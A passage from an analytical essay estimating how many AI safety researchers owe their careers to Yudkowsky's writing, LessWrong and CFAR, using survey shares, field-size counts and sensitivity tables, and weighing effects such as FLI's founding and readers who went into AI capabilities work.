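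Replacing McAleese's 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total to nearly 1,400. But Glass.ai's count was broad, including participants in bug bounties and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Mint that the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones.

Extending McAleese's growth rates, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, would give roughly 1,450 people by the end of 2026. Such extrapolations have been unreliable. His 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, but he later counted 604.

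### An estimate for the present field

The calculation itself is short:

*researchers due to the outreach = people in the field × share who name the outreach × average effect on those who name it*

An average effect of 30% means that, of every 100 people who name the outreach, 30 would not be in the field without it. In a field of 1,100 people, 11% to 21% is about 120 to 230 who would name Yudkowsky's writing, LessWrong or one of the related items as a top influence. If the average effect on them is 10% to 50%, the outreach accounts for about 12 to 115 researchers.

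That range depends on several assumptions, some of which are certainly false. One is that all 1,100 people are researchers. Others are that the whole field would answer as Open Philanthropy's respondents did, and that people who joined since 2023 would answer like those who joined earlier. The range also depends on the outreach having made no difference to anyone who left it out of their top four, and having discouraged no one from entering the field.

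Multiplying the middle values of 1,100 people, a 16% share and a 30% effect gives 53 researchers. The table shows how this number changes when one input varies and the other two stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low value | Researchers | High value | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 900 | 43 | 2,200 | 106 |
| Share who name the outreach | 11% | 36 | 21% | 69 |
| Average effect on those people | 10% | 18 | 50% | 88 |

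The result is 10 with all three inputs low and about 230 with all three high. The average effect changes the result most, by a factor of five, and has the least evidence behind it. Its assumed range of 10% to 50% is slightly below the 15% to 63% implied by the four MIRI researchers in CFAR's case studies, because people tend to overrate what a programme did for them. But those four were judging CFAR alone. Somebody who would have reached the field without a workshop might never have reached it without the Sequences, so the average for the outreach as a whole could be above 50%.

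The size of the field probably affects the estimate less than the table suggests. Most of the people missing from McAleese's list are likely to be academics and others with few ties to effective altruism or LessWrong, and few of them would name Yudkowsky. Suppose the list misses 1,100 people, of whom 2% would name the outreach, compared with 16% of those on it. Adding them would lower the share who name it from 16% to 9%. The number who name it would rise from 176 to 198, and the estimate would rise from 53 to 59 rather than doubling to 106.

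Growth since the survey is a more serious problem. The 2023 survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the field had perhaps 400 people. If the field now has 1,100, most of them may have arrived later, often through training programmes or news about AI, although some of the apparent growth is only due to McAleese's list being longer. If 16% of the earlier 400 would name the outreach but only 5% of the other 700 would, the share in the whole field is 9% and the estimate falls to 30. The 5% is an invented figure.

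Applying the survey to the field as it was when the survey was taken is safer. McAleese's figures for 2022 and early 2024 suggest about 500 people in 2023. The same shares then give 55 to 105 people who would name the outreach, and about 6 to 53 researchers who would not have been in the field without it. This estimate excludes anyone who has joined since, but it doesn't assume that the shares also hold for people who joined too late to be surveyed.

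Both versions may still overcount the researchers who named the outreach. This is because Open Philanthropy found many respondents through organisations close to effective altruism, and the people those organisations recruit are more likely than most to have read Yudkowsky.

The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes the outreach had no effect on people who don't name it. With a 16% share, that is 924 of the 1,100 people, so even a small effect on them matters. If just 3% of them would be doing something else without the outreach, that adds 28 researchers to the middle estimate of 53.

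All these figures count people in the field at a single point in time, so they leave out researchers who had already left and students who had not yet joined.

### The much smaller field of about 2015

A decade ago the field was small enough for one organisation to dominate it. McAleese's model gave about 50 people for 2015. A commenter who was around then remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI. McAleese conceded that 50 was too high, because his model used Google DeepMind's present safety staff of 30 as its figure for 2015.

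AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) tracks spending on AI safety. In 2014, almost all the work took place at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which together spent $1.75 million. Spending on the field reached $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. However, spending is a poor proxy for the number of researchers, because a researcher who moved from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI would add roughly ten times as much to these figures, and several researchers did move to companies in those years.

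AI Impacts also gives some staff numbers for the end of 2016. MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents on technical safety, and OpenAI and Google Brain had around one each. That makes about a dozen people at the main technical groups, excluding FHI and the universities.

The four MIRI researchers whom CFAR profiled were a third of that dozen, and Victoria Krakovna, who was on DeepMind's safety team by January 2017, was a fifth case. CFAR's share of the credit for the four was 0.6 to 2.5 researchers, or about 5% to 20% of the dozen. The 2025 estimate of 12 to 115 researchers is only 1% to 10% of the field. In January 2017 CFAR reported that most of MIRI's staff had attended one of its workshops, a far higher share than anyone would expect across the field today.

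Nobody surveyed the whole 2015 field about its influences, so a figure for it also requires guessing what share would have named the outreach. If the field had 30 people and half would have named it, an average effect of 10% to 50% gives between 1.5 and 7.5 researchers. Half is a plausible guess because MIRI alone had nearly a quarter of the people.

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI six years before he began the Sequences, so MIRI might still have existed without any outreach, with fewer mathematicians or different ones. Crediting the outreach with everyone at MIRI would therefore attribute to Yudkowsky's teaching some effects of his other work, such as founding the institute.

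Seven is small compared with the later estimates, but it may understate the outreach's effect. In a field of 30 people, one more person can decide what the field studies, start one of its institutions or hire the next ten people.

### The founding of the Future of Life Institute

Four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were CFAR alumni: Krakovna, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark. A headcount of researchers includes Krakovna, because she later did research at DeepMind, but leaves out almost everything else that followed from FLI's founding.

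Tallinn, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark attended a workshop in March 2013 and got to know Boston's rationality community that autumn. FLI opened in March 2014. Volunteers, some of them from that community, did much of the work. Krakovna coordinated them, and her group house, Citadel, was their base. Their largest project was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 for leading AI researchers and people who worked on safety. According to CFAR, the conference led to an open letter on research priorities, which more than 8,000 people signed, and to a $10 million grant from Elon Musk for safety research, to which Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million.

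Even on the founders' own accounts, it is disputable how much of this depended on the outreach. Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental in the birth" of the institute, and said seeing so many idealistic people gave him confidence the plan could work. But Tallinn, Tegmark and the fifth founder, Anthony Aguirre, had already collaborated on a conference in 2011, and by 2013 they wanted to do something more about existential risk. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community, FLI would probably not have taken the form it did, and the January 2015 conference might not have happened. She also thought some of the founders would most likely have started another project with similar aims.

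So the effect was plausibly more on FLI's timing and form than on whether anything like it existed. That effect could still be large, since AI Impacts credits FLI's grants with starting the growth of small technical projects in 2016, and most of the money for academic technical research at the time came through FLI.

To compare this with a count of careers, suppose, as an invented example, that $8 million of the grants paid for research at $100,000 per researcher-year, or 80 researcher-years. If there was a one-in-four chance that no such programme would have existed without the outreach, the outreach deserves credit for 20 of those years, equivalent to two ten-year careers. Most of the people who did the work would not have named CFAR or HPMOR in a survey, because a research grant brought them to the subject.

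Some of the money also went back into outreach. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) lists a recommended grant to Anna Salamon of CFAR for conferences and education. Adding FLI's total to CFAR's would double-count any researchers whom that grant brought in.

### Recruits who bring in others

Benya Fallenstein was MIRI's first major research hire after it turned to technical work, and she brought Nate Soares to the organization. Soares was heavily involved in MIRI's preparations for the Puerto Rico conference and became MIRI's executive director in May 2015, barely a year after joining. CFAR reports that Fallenstein also helped attract other researchers, and that Soares gave her the main credit for MIRI's research culture.

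If each researcher brings in an average of *r* others who would not have come otherwise, and they do the same in turn, the total for every original recruit is:

*1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)*

This holds when *r* is less than 1. With *r* at 0.3, an invented value, each recruit counts as about 1.4 researchers, and the estimate rises from 53 to 76. With *r* at 0.5, the estimate doubles to 106. Nobody has measured *r*, and it must have changed over time. In 2013 a new researcher could ask about a promising visitor and get him hired. Training programmes now do much of the recruiting, so a new researcher may bring in hardly anyone who would not have come anyway.

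The multiplier can also count people twice. If Fallenstein's recruits had read the Sequences themselves and say so in a survey, the 11% to 21% already includes them. The multiplier should apply only to people who owe their careers to an earlier recruit and do not name the outreach. These people overlap with the 3% of other people in the earlier example, so an investigator should add only one of the two allowances.

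Counting only researchers leaves out some of the largest indirect effects. Ryan Kidd, who ranked HPMOR fourth among his influences, is not counted because he runs a training programme instead of doing research. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), a podcast interview with him, calls that programme, MATS, the world's largest pipeline of AI safety research talent. If HPMOR made him slightly more likely to end up there, and he made MATS somewhat better than another director would have, the novel's effect through him could exceed its effect on many individual researchers. His effect on MATS could also be close to zero, since the programme already existed as a pilot before he helped to run it.

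### People the outreach put off

A net figure has to subtract people who would have entered AI safety without first meeting the rationality community. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey has the only relevant numbers, and they are more about respondents' feelings than their careers.

Rose classed ten of the survey's 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. These ten drew more negative feelings on average than the others, though some of them scored very well. One of the low scores may be due to chance, because few people expressed a positive or negative feeling. The lowest score went to an influence outside the ten, for which only 17% of the non-neutral feelings were positive.

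A fair number of people found some part of the rationality community irritating, but few of them thought that it had made them less useful. For all but a few of the 34, less than 10% of the points came from answers saying that an influence had hindered someone. Open Philanthropy concluded that leaving these answers out would barely change the results.

That is mildly reassuring, but the survey did not reach people who had been put off altogether, so it doesn't show how many researchers to subtract. If the outreach put off one future researcher for every five it brought in (a made-up ratio), the range of 12 to 115 would fall to about 10 to 92. The net effect would be zero only if the outreach put off as many future researchers as it brought in, and there is no evidence that it put off anywhere near that many.

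### Readers who went on to make AI more powerful

Some of Yudkowsky's readers took jobs building the technology he had warned them about, but nobody knows how many. If his readers at the four companies in Mint's report held the same mix of jobs as their colleagues, only about one in thirty would work on safety. They are surely more likely than their colleagues to choose safety work, but even if a third of them do, twice as many work in other jobs.

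Whether to count those people as a harm depends on what one thinks faster progress does. Scott Alexander set out one side of the argument in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written in the year OpenAI was founded. He argued that publishing AI designs lets anybody use the full power of whatever exists, and that the most careless person in the world will do so first. He granted that openness also prevents anyone from gaining too much power by being the sole owner of an AI. But he thought this benefit applied to a world where AI improves slowly and is easy to control.

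Alexander was writing about publication, but his reasoning extends fairly naturally to taking a job, because a company's advances tend to reach its competitors whether or not it publishes them. If AI is hard to control, an engineer who brings powerful systems forward by a month leaves the people trying to make them safe with a month less to work. Yudkowsky expects such systems to be catastrophic by default, so he has every reason to count that engineer as a negative.

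Dario Amodei acted on a different view when he left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused company. The case for such a company is that others will build powerful AI regardless, so it is better if some of the leading developers worry about it. On this view, an HPMOR reader who improves Anthropic's models helps keep a careful company among the leading developers. Anthropic also told Mint that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 substantially understated how many people worked on reducing the risks of advanced AI.

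Similarly, Open Philanthropy's scoring in 2020 counted much of OpenAI's influence on its own staff as a benefit, because the advisers gave those employees high weights. This is weak evidence about capabilities work in particular, since the advisers may have invited mostly safety researchers from OpenAI. The survey also took place shortly before several OpenAI employees left and formed Anthropic.

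Anthropic's argument that "others will build it anyway" has some merit, but its strength depends on whether a careful company at the front makes its rivals more careful or only gives them one more competitor to beat. A survey of readers can't show which. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the argument, and any company in a race can make it.

The weight given to harm from AI engineers can easily determine whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose the outreach brought in 50 extra safety researchers and 100 extra engineers who make models more powerful. If each engineer does a tenth as much harm as a researcher does good, the net gain is worth 40 researchers. If each does half as much harm, the gain is zero, and above that it is negative. A net estimate therefore depends more on its maker's view of AI companies than on the outreach, so it is more informative to give the two numbers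 separately.

Companies with thousands of applicants would probably have hired somebody else for most engineering jobs. People often give this as a reason to leave the engineers out, and it does make the downside much smaller. But the same reasoning applies to safety jobs at those companies. Anyone who uses it to dismiss the 100 engineers must also reduce the count of 50 researchers, at least for those whose employers could have found someone just as good.
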